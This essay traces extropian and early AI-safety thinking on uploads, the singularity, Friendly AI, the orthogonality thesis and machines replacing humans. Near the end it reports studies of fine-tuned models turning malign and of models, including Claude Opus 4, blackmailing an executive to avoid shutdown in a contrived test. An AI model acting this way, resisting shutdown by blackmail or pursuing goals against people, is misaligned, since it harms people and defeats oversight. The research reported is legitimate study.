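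The surviving record is large but patchy. Usenet servers deleted old posts to save disk space, so only the posts that somebody copied remain. One company sold whole feeds on CD-ROM. Judging by the article numbers on two of its discs, sci.nanotech carried about a dozen posts a week in late 1992. A dated post can prove that somebody had an idea by a certain day, but not how many readers agreed with it. In moderated groups, we also can't see which posts the moderator rejected.

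### The extropians' answer

The extropians were more organised. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They coined the title to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More also wrote the movement's principles, which in the early 1990s were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order is order that arises without a planner, as in a market, and this principle gave the movement its libertarian character. The extropians started their mailing list in 1991.

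Good and Weizenbaum had treated people and machines as two sides, one of which might lose. The extropians replied that nobody had to stay on the losing side. A person who uploaded, perhaps through the clump-by-clump surgery that Moravec described, would keep her memories, friends and plans, and could then improve herself as fast as any machine. Those who preferred to stay biological would keep their property, and an economy full of fast minds would grow so quickly that even a small share of it would make them rich. The new minds would respect that share because they relied on the same laws in dealing with one another, and because many of them had been human. If all this held, people would have no reason to fear their successors, who would be their descendants, their colleagues and later versions of themselves.

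This is a better answer than Moravec's comparison with children, because it gives living people something to gain and doesn't rely on the machines' gratitude. But it works only if uploading preserves the person, which Penrose denied, and arrives in time and at a price people can pay. The law also has to survive while the people it protects become a slow and shrinking minority.

### Who said it first

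Roughly the first five years of the extropians' mailing list are still missing from the archive, so it is hard to tell which extropian first had an idea. Muehlhauser's timeline of AI risk gives 1998 as the list's first public year, but public copies go back at least to 1996. In September 1996, for example, Dan Clemmensen could not see why uploads would multiply faster than people. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Poor Masses*, answered that because uploads are digital, "they are easily copied".

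A reader who had only the archive might date the point about copying to that 1996 post, but Hanson had already published it in *Extropy* in 1994. In his acknowledgments there, he thanks ten people for earlier discussions, many of which he says took place on the list. Some of the reasoning may therefore have come from Ralph Merkle or Tim May, in messages that the public can't read. So a 1997 message in the archive can show that an idea was circulating by then, but not that the sender was the first to have it.

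Some dates in the archive of the *Extropians* list are unreliable. The index for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders had set their clocks wrongly. Discussion on the list ranged well beyond superintelligence. That month's subjects included AI, gun laws, the safety of tofu, copyright, goat's milk and Burning Man.

Boyd Kane, working with Anthropic's model Claude, made the list easier to search by building *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which at first held about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over about eight years. It groups messages by topic, explains old jargon and links to saved copies of dead web pages. Adrian Tymes, who had been on the old list, then told Kane that the members had moved to a new one after technical trouble. Adding the newer messages brought the collection to 256,000 over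 20 years. Tymes noticed a change of mood in the recent messages, where members were discussing self-improving AI, once a hypothetical, with actual examples.

Another reader of the archive was repeatedly surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and human extinction was already there in 1996. The same reader checked forecasts from 1995, in which Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other extropians estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither had happened by 2026, so any date before then was too early. The forecasts are some evidence of the extropians' optimism about biology and space, but little evidence of how well they judged AI, where events have moved much faster.

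### Hanson's economics of copied people

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what the extropian answer would mean for people who have to earn a living. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest tasks, and that computers might match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think. He argued that engineers could still copy a brain, much as a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how it works. The engineers would need a good model of how each small unit of the brain responds to its neighbours, and a way to record every unit and connection in one particular brain.

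His main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can even borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages.

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and that she would think life worth living on $15,000, including the loan payments. She would readily copy herself at the going wage, and would keep making copies until competition among them brought the wage down to $15,000. Lawyers who wouldn't work for that would leave the trade, but there would be more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them would be her copies. One such person is enough to cause this, or a few if they can't conspire to keep wages up. Hanson expected uploads to spread into trades they hadn't learned, since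 lenders would pay to train one upload and then copy it. In a footnote he made a good guess that janitors' jobs would be safer for longer than programmers'.

The copying would also change what people value. Human generations take decades, so natural selection has had little time to act on modern attitudes to work and family. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories turned out bodies, and investors would speed up the selection by lending to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Hanson expected the winners to value life even when it was hard, to give up pleasures that did not pay for themselves, and to have little use for children, who take years to become productive. If a copy ran out of money and was evicted from its brain, the other copies would treat the loss like being too drunk to remember a party. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because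 lineages that invested well would outgrow those that merely copied themselves wildly.

Hanson argued that this could leave almost everyone better off, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. Whether a particular person gained would depend on what she owned. Suppose a nurse and a landlord are each worth $1 million, counting the value of their future wages. The nurse has $900,000 in future wages and $100,000 in shares, while the landlord has $300,000 in future wages and $700,000 in property. If wages lose nine-tenths of their value and other assets triple, the landlord ends up with $2.13 million and the nurse with $390,000. Their combined wealth rises from $2 million to $2.52 million, even though the nurse loses more than half of hers. Hanson wanted people to swap part of their future wages for shares in advance. If they didn't, he thought governments should tax uploads and compensate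 the losers instead of banning the technology. He admitted that politicians often fail to find such bargains and that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

Hanson was also untroubled that the copies would be poor. He reasoned that uploads who chose to copy themselves preferred many poor copies to one rich one, just as parents accept the expense of children. But lenders would have selected these people for their willingness to make that choice, and stolen copies would not have consented even to that extent. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

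To explain why uploads might not revolt, Hanson asked why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. His answer was that short people know another group, such as blond people, might be next, and that some of their best friends are tall. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he advised letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and not treating them as property. This advice is sensible, but it would be hard to follow in the economy he described. To an upload running at 260 times human speed, an hour's chat with an ordinary person would feel like nearly eleven days. Hanson expected fast uploads to form their own communities. They would be poor and would send much of their pay to creditors outside who lived at slower speeds, which resembles his description of the segregated classes that have rebelled in the past.

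The essay also undermines the claim that humanity would have no successors. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job, and he told everyone else to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". The copies would have human minds, but those minds would come from very few people.

AI has instead come before uploads, since AI systems already do a good deal of professional work and nobody has uploaded a human being. Hanson's argument about wages still applies, because a company can copy a trained model even more easily than a lender could finance an upload. His advice also applies, since he recommended the same precautions, in a footnote, in case AI came first. The extropians' main consolation no longer applies, because people cannot yet join the machines that compete with them.

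Some list members had worried about timing. In August 1999, in the thread *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, one participant guessed that nanotechnology would produce weapons within three months of arriving, defences against some accidents within a year, and uploading only after four years. Another participant, who favoured uploading, thought it "more than ever the superior option" if time was no longer a factor, but by the first participant's estimates, weapons would arrive years before uploading.

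Hanson kept working on the scenario for two decades. He was writing a book about it when he talked to io9 for *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The book came out in 2016 as *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for a brain emulation). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says he usually reacts to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

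### The debate of September 1998

By 1998 the list had discussed Vinge's Singularity for years without settling much, and Hanson tried to organize the discussion. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) announced that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words, and that the list would then debate the comments with Vinge for two weeks. Thirteen people replied, according to his introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Good, Minsky and Moravec were invited but did not reply.

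In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Nick Bostrom explained that people had misunderstood one another because they used "singularity" for three different claims: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would appear, and that nobody could predict what came next. Vinge soon softened the third, from "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable". In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson accepted this change and turned to speed.

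The best argument about whether people could understand posthumans came from Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption software, in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson, Vinge and colleagues, 1998). He was responding to the common claim that a posthuman would be to us as we are to insects, and that we could therefore understand nothing about it. Finney pointed out that insects don't understand anything. They have a simple model of the world built into their behaviour, so the fair test is whether that model copes with humans as well as it copes with everything else. On the whole it does. Butterflies treat us as large animals and fly away, which usually works, and fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living alongside us. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their thoughts.

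This is a clever repair of the analogy, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A butterfly's model can handle a child with a net but doesn't account for a farmer ploughing up the meadow, which kills far more butterflies. Insects also acquired their models through natural selection, with huge numbers dying over many generations, whereas people would be meeting posthumans for the first time.

Hanson rejected the comparison with animals altogether. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and can learn about minds unlike their own. Damien Sullivan had made a related point on the list two years earlier, in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Sullivan, 1996). He doubted that a human from a few thousand years ago would find our society beyond understanding, since a child from that time would grow up here like any other. He asked whether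 the Singularity was supposed to baffle even a human raised after it. If it wouldn't, much of its strangeness comes from not having grown up with it, and no superior kind of thought is needed to explain that strangeness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the change would come as a sudden break. Hanson took the argument from an essay on Yudkowsky's website. Suppose that computers as able as humans take over the work of designing computers, and need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling also takes two years of their time, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes for us. The next two doublings take six months and three months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed is infinite.

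Hanson replied that if progress in computing depended so directly on how much thinking went into it, the effect should be visible in past progress. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the time computers took to double in speed had not shrunk to match. And no one would expect to halve that time by hiring twice as many chip designers next year. In his written comment he explained that people make the easiest improvements first, so although computers had been making engineers much more capable for decades, "their design tasks got harder".

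Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series as an illustration, not a forecast. His better argument was that every growth rate in Hanson's evidence came from unenhanced human minds. Once technology improved the minds that produce technology, he thought, the old rates would be a poor guide to future growth. Sullivan was not convinced that this would be new, since engineers already needed each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that loop gave exponential growth, but not why growth should become explosive.

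Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even very fast minds would have to run experiments, raise money and deal with slower people and firms, and he noted that offices had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford likewise wrote that a "simple resistive term" removes any singularity. In Yudkowsky's series, for example, if each doubling also required three months to build a factory, however fast the designers thought, speed could double at most four times a year and would never become infinite.

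The gradual side had the better argument about infinity, but four doublings a year still make computers 16 times faster every year. Finney had argued that computers would provide most of the world's thinking power within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might only double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. An economy growing at that rate is 32 times larger after a decade. The difference between a surge and a singularity may not matter much to a person wondering whether her skills, savings or government will keep up.

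Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff, arising from networks of many small processors. He thought the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage such complicated software. Hanson then gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing. Yudkowsky summed up the fortnight's debate in a parody of the King James Bible, in which a mathematician, an economist and several others each see the Singularity in terms of their own profession and "are still debating".

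Near the end of the discussion, Michael Lorrey proposed that the Singularity was a horizon. As people improved their own minds they would see further, so it would keep receding and nobody would reach it. Alexander Chislenko had gone further in his written comment. He admitted that improving something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, which he called "death forward", and advised people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things.

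Vinge accepted that someone who became more than human might well see only a horizon. But he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. One could say the embryo has simply been enhanced, but hardly anyone would say it has moved along to better things. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an embryo, unlike an adult, has no memories or plans to lose. That difference helps the extropians if the upgraded mind still cares about what the adult cared about, but it often would not on Hanson's account of how uploads would compete.

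Lorrey also told those who fell behind not to feel bad, since there would always be "niches and reservations and uses" for people at every level. By then the extropian answer applied only to people who kept upgrading. Everyone else would have successors and would live in a place much like the nature preserve Moravec had imagined for them.

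## From hastening superintelligence to choosing its goals

Lorrey's niches for slower people would last only as long as the upgraded minds wanted to keep them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was posting to the extropians' list at 17, thought superhuman minds would want whatever was truly right, so people should build one as fast as they could. Within five years he was writing a book-length manual on how to give an AI the right goals. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, had told him on the list that somebody would have to give it those goals.

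### "They'll handle everything else"

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled coming across Vinge's idea in a library book. He read one sentence about a point in history where extrapolation breaks down, agreed with it, and knew at once how he would spend his life. A few months later he put up a web page called *Staring Into the Singularity*. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) advertised the page to the list, saying it included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

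He expected that to be in about 2025. In *Nanotechnology*, a letter he copied to the list, Yudkowsky (1996) assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that computers, which then performed 10¹², double in power every eighteen months. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes nearly 17 doublings, or 25 years. After that, the computers would do the research themselves, and computing power would reach infinity within three more years, by the kind of shrinking series that Hanson attacked in 1998. Yudkowsky admitted that his arguments were "totally implausible", since a dish of doubling bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days, but he added that bacteria can't think.

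In December 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that nanotechnology, AI and the improvement of human intelligence deserved its attention, because people had to deal with them before the Singularity. He did not think the list should spend time on whether the superhuman minds, which he called Powers after a word in one of Vinge's novels, would be ethical. His answer was "of course", and he said people should "make transhumans ASAP and they'll handle everything else".

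He wanted to hurry because something else might kill everyone first. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that as technology improves, it takes fewer people to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology could do it. Waiting would not remove that danger, and nuclear war could come in the meantime. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) therefore set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person and keeps redesigning itself. It also called for an institute to fund the work, and he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He had more time than he thought, because nobody has yet built the nanotechnology he feared.

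### Why he trusted a superintelligence

Some subscribers thought all this sounded like religion. Yudkowsky answered with an argument about how minds handle goals:

1. Most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, so that she can blow her nose, so that it stops itching.
2. A capable mind checks whether its goals are justified. If there is a tissue within reach, it need not cross the room.
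3. A mind that keeps checking arrives at goals that evolution or its upbringing simply put there, with no justification.
4. It will then look for a goal that justifies itself. If there is one, it holds for every mind, much as a true explanation of consciousness would.
5. A superintelligence would follow that goal in preference to the ones its makers gave it.

He concluded that building in Asimov's Laws could backfire badly. He wrote that the Powers will know if human lives have an objective meaning, and that if they have none, he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

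The problem is in the move from the third step to the fourth. The woman checks whether crossing the room is justified by asking whether it serves her wish for a tissue. Every check of this kind uses a further goal. The goal at the top of the chain has no further goal to be checked against, so a mind can stop there without having made a mistake.

By 1998 his position had become more consistent and much more alarming. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that he had had no idea what "ethical" meant when he called the Powers ethical, and that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for its atoms. He thought people's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force, and he saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question. He was still sure that arbitrary goals chosen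 by programmers would not last. He argued that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that a mind that keeps rewriting itself will hold on to truths, whereas an arbitrary goal, once lost, is gone for good. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is a level of intelligence at which this loss becomes certain, at least for AIs that humans could design. The essay lists sixteen ways in which people might go on living alongside superintelligence. The last is that the machines keep goals that humans programmed into them, which he called "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous and must not be tried".

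In January 1999 Yudkowsky summarised his philosophy, which he called Externalism, in three rules. He held that right and wrong are as real as the mass of a particle, that nobody yet knows what they are, and that they are probably as strange as quantum physics, since human instincts have no influence on them. He thought people who put their own survival first were obeying "genetic puppet strings".

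Yudkowsky told the list the next day that he only assumed an objective morality exists, because otherwise there would be nothing to choose between. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay he wrote in 2008, reconstructs the full argument as he remembered it from 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility cannot affect any decision. People can therefore act as if life has a meaning. They have failed to find it, so they should build something that can.

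To use invented numbers, suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that life has a meaning. If it does, hurrying to build a superintelligence is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8. If it doesn't, both are worth nothing. The expected value of hurrying is then 1 and that of waiting is 0.8, and hurrying has the higher expected value at any chance above zero.

### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom attacked the rule that nobody knows what morality is. In December 1998 he wrote that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people already know some simple moral truths, he argued, one of them may be that those now alive should get the chance to survive, and it would then be right to wait a year if that greatly improved their chances. Yudkowsky would say only that such torture was at least 90 per cent likely not to be right, though he added that he would cheerfully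 shoot the torturer. He argued that if survival really mattered, the superintelligences would see that for themselves. He thought there would be a real problem if morality did not bind them, but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

Bostrom agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but argued that it might not act on that knowledge. He pointed out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He therefore concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, including a high value on human survival.

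Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", because a machine with too rigid a definition might keep people alive forever, forbid them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. Small errors in the starting values might cancel out or grow as the machine improved, and nobody could predict which. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck and said that people who tried to slow it down would at best get run over.

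Bostrom (1998) proposed getting involved early in the development of superintelligence in order to steer it. He wanted to define a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. The definition need not cover every case, because a superintelligence could work out how people had meant it to apply. As a safeguard, he suggested a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic vote. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom replied that everyone might be doomed. He added that people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because they want to survive.

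The next day Bostrom replied to another subscriber, who had said that nobody could outwit a superintelligence. He said the trick was to choose values that would leave it with no wish to hurt us: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." In March 1999 he answered the claim that arbitrary goals wear away. He argued that a mind judges a proposed change of values by the values it already has, so it will not rationally give up its most fundamental ones, though they may change in other ways, as people's do at puberty. Yudkowsky had said that his own fundamental value was to do what is right, which Bostrom thought was almost empty as an instruction.

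Bostrom was right that intelligence alone would not supply the motive. Yudkowsky's objection was also good, and it still held after the theory he was defending had been abandoned, because Bostrom's plan could also produce a machine that faithfully carries out a bad definition of "human". The democratic clause helps only if the machine interprets it as intended, and someone would first have to define who gets a vote.

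### The case he had left blank

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000, when it struck him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, presumably had that preference. The obvious answer was that if nothing is right, respecting Atkins's preference isn't right either. But people with such preferences would have reason to oppose the project and support a rival, and Yudkowsky hated the idea of a fight over who built the first superintelligence. He also felt that a man who helps you out of altruism should not have cause to regret it.

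In the invented numbers above, this doubt changes the case in which life has no objective meaning, where Yudkowsky had put only zeros. If hurrying is worth −5 to the people concerned in that case, because it may get everyone killed, and waiting is worth 0, the score for hurrying falls from 1 to −3.5, since the case has a probability of 90 per cent. Waiting still scores 0.8. It is debatable whether the two scales are comparable, but the case now affects the total.

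Yudkowsky expected the repair to be small. He would work out a fallback morality for the AI to use if no true one turned up, so he had to think for the first time about how to write a morality into a program. In September 2000 he took a short break from his main paper to do it. The following April, he told the list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the side project was now twice as long as the rest of the paper.

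These recollections date from eight years after the events, and he warned that others had already corrected him once. His posts from 1998 and 1999 confirm what he used to believe, but the main evidence for why he stopped believing it is his own account.

### Friendly AI, and Minsky's warning

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the finished work. It defines Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world to any level of ability it may reach later. This rules out methods that work only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, so its good behaviour had to come from its own goals.

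Yudkowsky considered a sceptic who tells an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the whole solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. He replied that everyone who hears this story, including the sceptic, knows at once that the AI has behaved badly. People make that judgment using complex mental machinery that no short definition captures. If an AI could fully understand that machinery, people might not have to choose between a useful AI and a safe one.

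He wanted such an AI to separate what people value from what they believe. On an imaginary planet, one party insists on driving on the left and another on the right. Both treat it as a moral issue, but both want fewer people to die in accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. The example is almost too convenient, because the two parties share a goal, and people who disagree about abortion or capital punishment often don't.

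Some of his old faith remains in the book. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. He still hoped for a mind with better moral judgment than ours, but he now thought somebody had to design that judgment into it.

Marvin Minsky had described part of the difficulty in his afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*. In his revised text of October 1984, he imagined programmers telling enormous programs what they want, by gesture or example, instead of writing out procedures. The more freedom people give a program to choose its methods, he argued, the more likely they are to discover too late that it has misread the goal, as in the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. If they then let programs increase their own powers, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for the machines to put their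 goals ahead of ours.

Minsky put a less familiar danger between these two. He thought people deceive themselves when they believe that they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly, since nobody has a single pure set of wishes hidden inside. Someone with three wishes from a genie might well use the first to ask, "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most". This is a problem for *Creating Friendly AI*, because an AI that perfectly understood a person's judgments would see that they conflict and would still need some way to settle the conflict.

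### How the old theory finally went

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought of Friendliness mainly as a precaution. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he compares himself at that stage to a teenager who knows that car crashes happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. He still did not know whether a superintelligence could spend its existence on something pointless.

Yudkowsky changed his mind some time after 2002, while he was trying to write a science fiction story. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen, with no mind behind it. He already had two other examples of things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. The third example led him to see that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

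A mind, on this description, takes in information, predicts what each available action would lead to, and picks the action whose result ranks highest. The ranking can be anything, and the process has no step for finding a true ranking or favoring one over others. He then asked what his own 1997 design would have done, and decided that it would have wiped out the human species for nothing, turning everything it could reach into general-purpose equipment, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. The design's instructions were to prepare for a goal nobody had specified, which gives a machine reason to collect whatever would be useful for almost any goal.

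### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. If a strong chess program's scoring were reversed so that it ranked lost positions highest, it would search as many moves ahead as before, but use all that skill to get itself checkmated. Similarly, a superintelligent paperclip-maker could understand exactly why people object to being turned into paperclips, perhaps better than they do, and use that knowledge to overcome their resistance.

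Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, object that a mind that surpasses ours in everything should discover moral facts, as it would discover new facts in physics. The reply, which Bostrom gave in 1998, is that knowing what is right is different from wanting to do it. The objection therefore needs a further premise, moral internalism, which holds that nobody can truly judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. The young Yudkowsky's "Externalism" relied on this premise, despite its name. Yudkowsky stated the thesis partly as a rejection of internalism in a list of claims that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. Caplan found the wording full of jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

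A machine that says "this is wrong" and carries on regardless can still have every ability it needs to build factories and outwit its opponents, even if we call it irrational. An internalist can insist that such a machine has not really grasped what "wrong" means. The internalist may be right, but then the machine lacks a kind of understanding that it doesn't need for those tasks.

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that human-friendly goals are too complicated to write out, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goals, and to do that it would have to reason about them. It would also see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so its reasoning might come to take everyone's goals into account. This argument is more promising than an appeal to moral facts because it starts from how someone might actually build the machine. But the designers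 would have to give the machine some initial aim of getting its goals right by human standards.

The thesis is about which minds are possible. It gives no reason to think that the AIs people build will mostly have terrible goals, and someone who accepts it can still expect ordinary engineering to produce AIs with decent goals.

### Replacement as an accident

Bostrom first wrote about superintelligence as a forecaster. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) he suggested that philosophers could usefully study such questions. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued that superhuman AI might well arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. During the argument over the truck, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that he hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on how to control a superintelligence.

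Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. It listed "badly programmed superintelligence" alongside nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroids. In his example, which is very close to Yudkowsky's sceptic, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Bostrom stressed that people usually manage new dangers by trial and error, which fails when nobody survives a disaster to learn from it.

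In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence friendliness as its top goal, and cited *Creating Friendly AI*. He repeated his earlier point that a mind does not willingly give up its fundamental values, arguing that somebody who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you was never your friend. The paper also includes the paperclip machine, a thought experiment whose inventor is uncertain. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and the former extropian Anders Sandberg each thought he might have invented it.

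This was a large change from the writers of the 1970s and 1980s. Jastrow had described the successor as the next stage of evolution, and Moravec as a child who would naturally outgrow its parents. Yudkowsky's image of a truck was less comforting, but it made the event seem just as hard to prevent. In Bostrom's papers, the same event results from a mistake in a goal system, so people might prevent it by finding the mistake in time. He did not class replacement itself as the disaster, because his definition covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include machines that fulfilled its potential.

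He still wanted superintelligence to come soon, however. The 2003 paper argues that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive the dangers of both. This is the reasoning of *The Plan to Singularity*, with the added condition that the machine must be friendly. Academia was slow to worry about that condition. The same year, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom was still defending the more basic claim that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within fifty years and that this deserved serious attention.

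### Goals that nobody writes down

Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. In January 2026 he met Sandberg, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, all old members of the list, for an online debate that Mindplex reported. He complained that developers now train large neural networks instead of designing a goal system that anyone could inspect, and that nobody can see inside these networks well enough to know what their goals are. Max More answered that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI might prevent it. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument to Bostrom in 1998, when he asked whether the 150,000 people who die each day were a reason to push faster.

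Training has changed which half of Bostrom's plan looks difficult. Language models can now explain what a person who asks for a mathematical proof would and would not want done to the solar system, without anyone having written out a definition. Making the models want to act accordingly looks harder. Developers try to train that in too, by rewarding good behaviour in many examples, and then have to find out whether it extends to situations the examples did not cover.

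Training sometimes changes a model's behavior far more broadly than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes and did not mention them. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were malign, and some said that AI should enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples explained that they wanted the insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant who would supply insecure code without disclosing it. The experiment also gives the orthogonality thesis some practical support, since a little extra training gave the model very different aims while leaving it about as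 capable as before.

Good behaviour in training can also fail to carry over to new situations. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account. In one version, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which had been through extensive safety training, tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials. The researchers had designed the story to make blackmail the obvious way to avoid shutdown and left few alternatives, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in a real office.

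## Does competition make replacement unavoidable?

Suppose developers solve this problem, and every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Moravec thought that machines would replace people even then. In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec wrote that even benevolent machines threaten us, as "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". His argument is about which societies grow, so it hardly depends on the goals of any machine. Assembled from his two essays of the 1970s, it goes like this:

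1. Machines as clever as people would cost less to make and maintain, would never tire, and could work where people cannot live.
2. Their owners would set them to designing better machines, so they would improve much faster than people can.
3. Societies with more machines per person would therefore grow faster.
4. Societies compete for resources, and the ones that grow fastest come to dominate.
5. A country that gave up developing technology would fall behind its rivals and lose its influence or its independence.
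6. If all of humanity gave it up, some disaster would eventually wipe out a species too weak to cope.
7. So the machines will go on multiplying, and in the long run, as Moravec put it, "the ratio of people to machines approaches zero".

His best evidence for the first premise came from space exploration. The Apollo programme spent $40 billion to put people on the Moon, while Viking landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. Only machines have visited other planets since then. For the fifth premise, he imagined the United States halting its technological development and succumbing to the Soviet army or to its trading partners. Instead, the Soviet Union fell behind in computing and much else, and collapsed.

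### A smaller share of a larger total

The ratio of people to machines can approach zero while the number of people rises, so the conclusion does not imply extinction. Suppose a society starts with equal numbers of people and machines. The people increase by 1 per cent a year, and the machines double every two years. After 20 years there are 1,024 times as many machines and 1.22 times as many people, or about 12 people for every 10,000 machines. After 40 years there are about 14 people for every 10 million machines, even though the number of people has kept growing. Moravec recognised this: "Humans will not necessarily become fewer, but the machines will multiply faster."

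Outnumbering people is little evidence of control, since microprocessors have outnumbered people for decades without being in charge. If machines also make the decisions, a falling ratio of people to machines is enough for them to succeed humanity as the leading intelligence, but that ratio can fall without anyone being killed.

### What extinction would take

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) distinguished two ways one kind of creature can lose out to another. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, while its share of the population and wealth keeps falling. Moravec's premises support only the second outcome. To conclude that humans will die out, he must also assume that people and machines compete for the same scarce resources and that people cannot keep enough of them to live.

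That has happened to other animals. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors took over their work, and owners stopped breeding animals that were no longer worth the cost of feeding. People are better placed than horses because they own property, vote, and can have children without an employer's permission.

Ownership matters most here, as it did for the nurse and the landlord in Hanson's example. Suppose the land that feeds one person rents for $1,000 a year, and the rent doubles every two years because of demand for solar panels to power machines. Someone with a fixed income of $20,000 can no longer pay after nine years. Someone who owns the land, or shares in the companies bidding for it, gets richer as the rent rises. So the further premise may be true of some people but not others, as long as the law still protects property.

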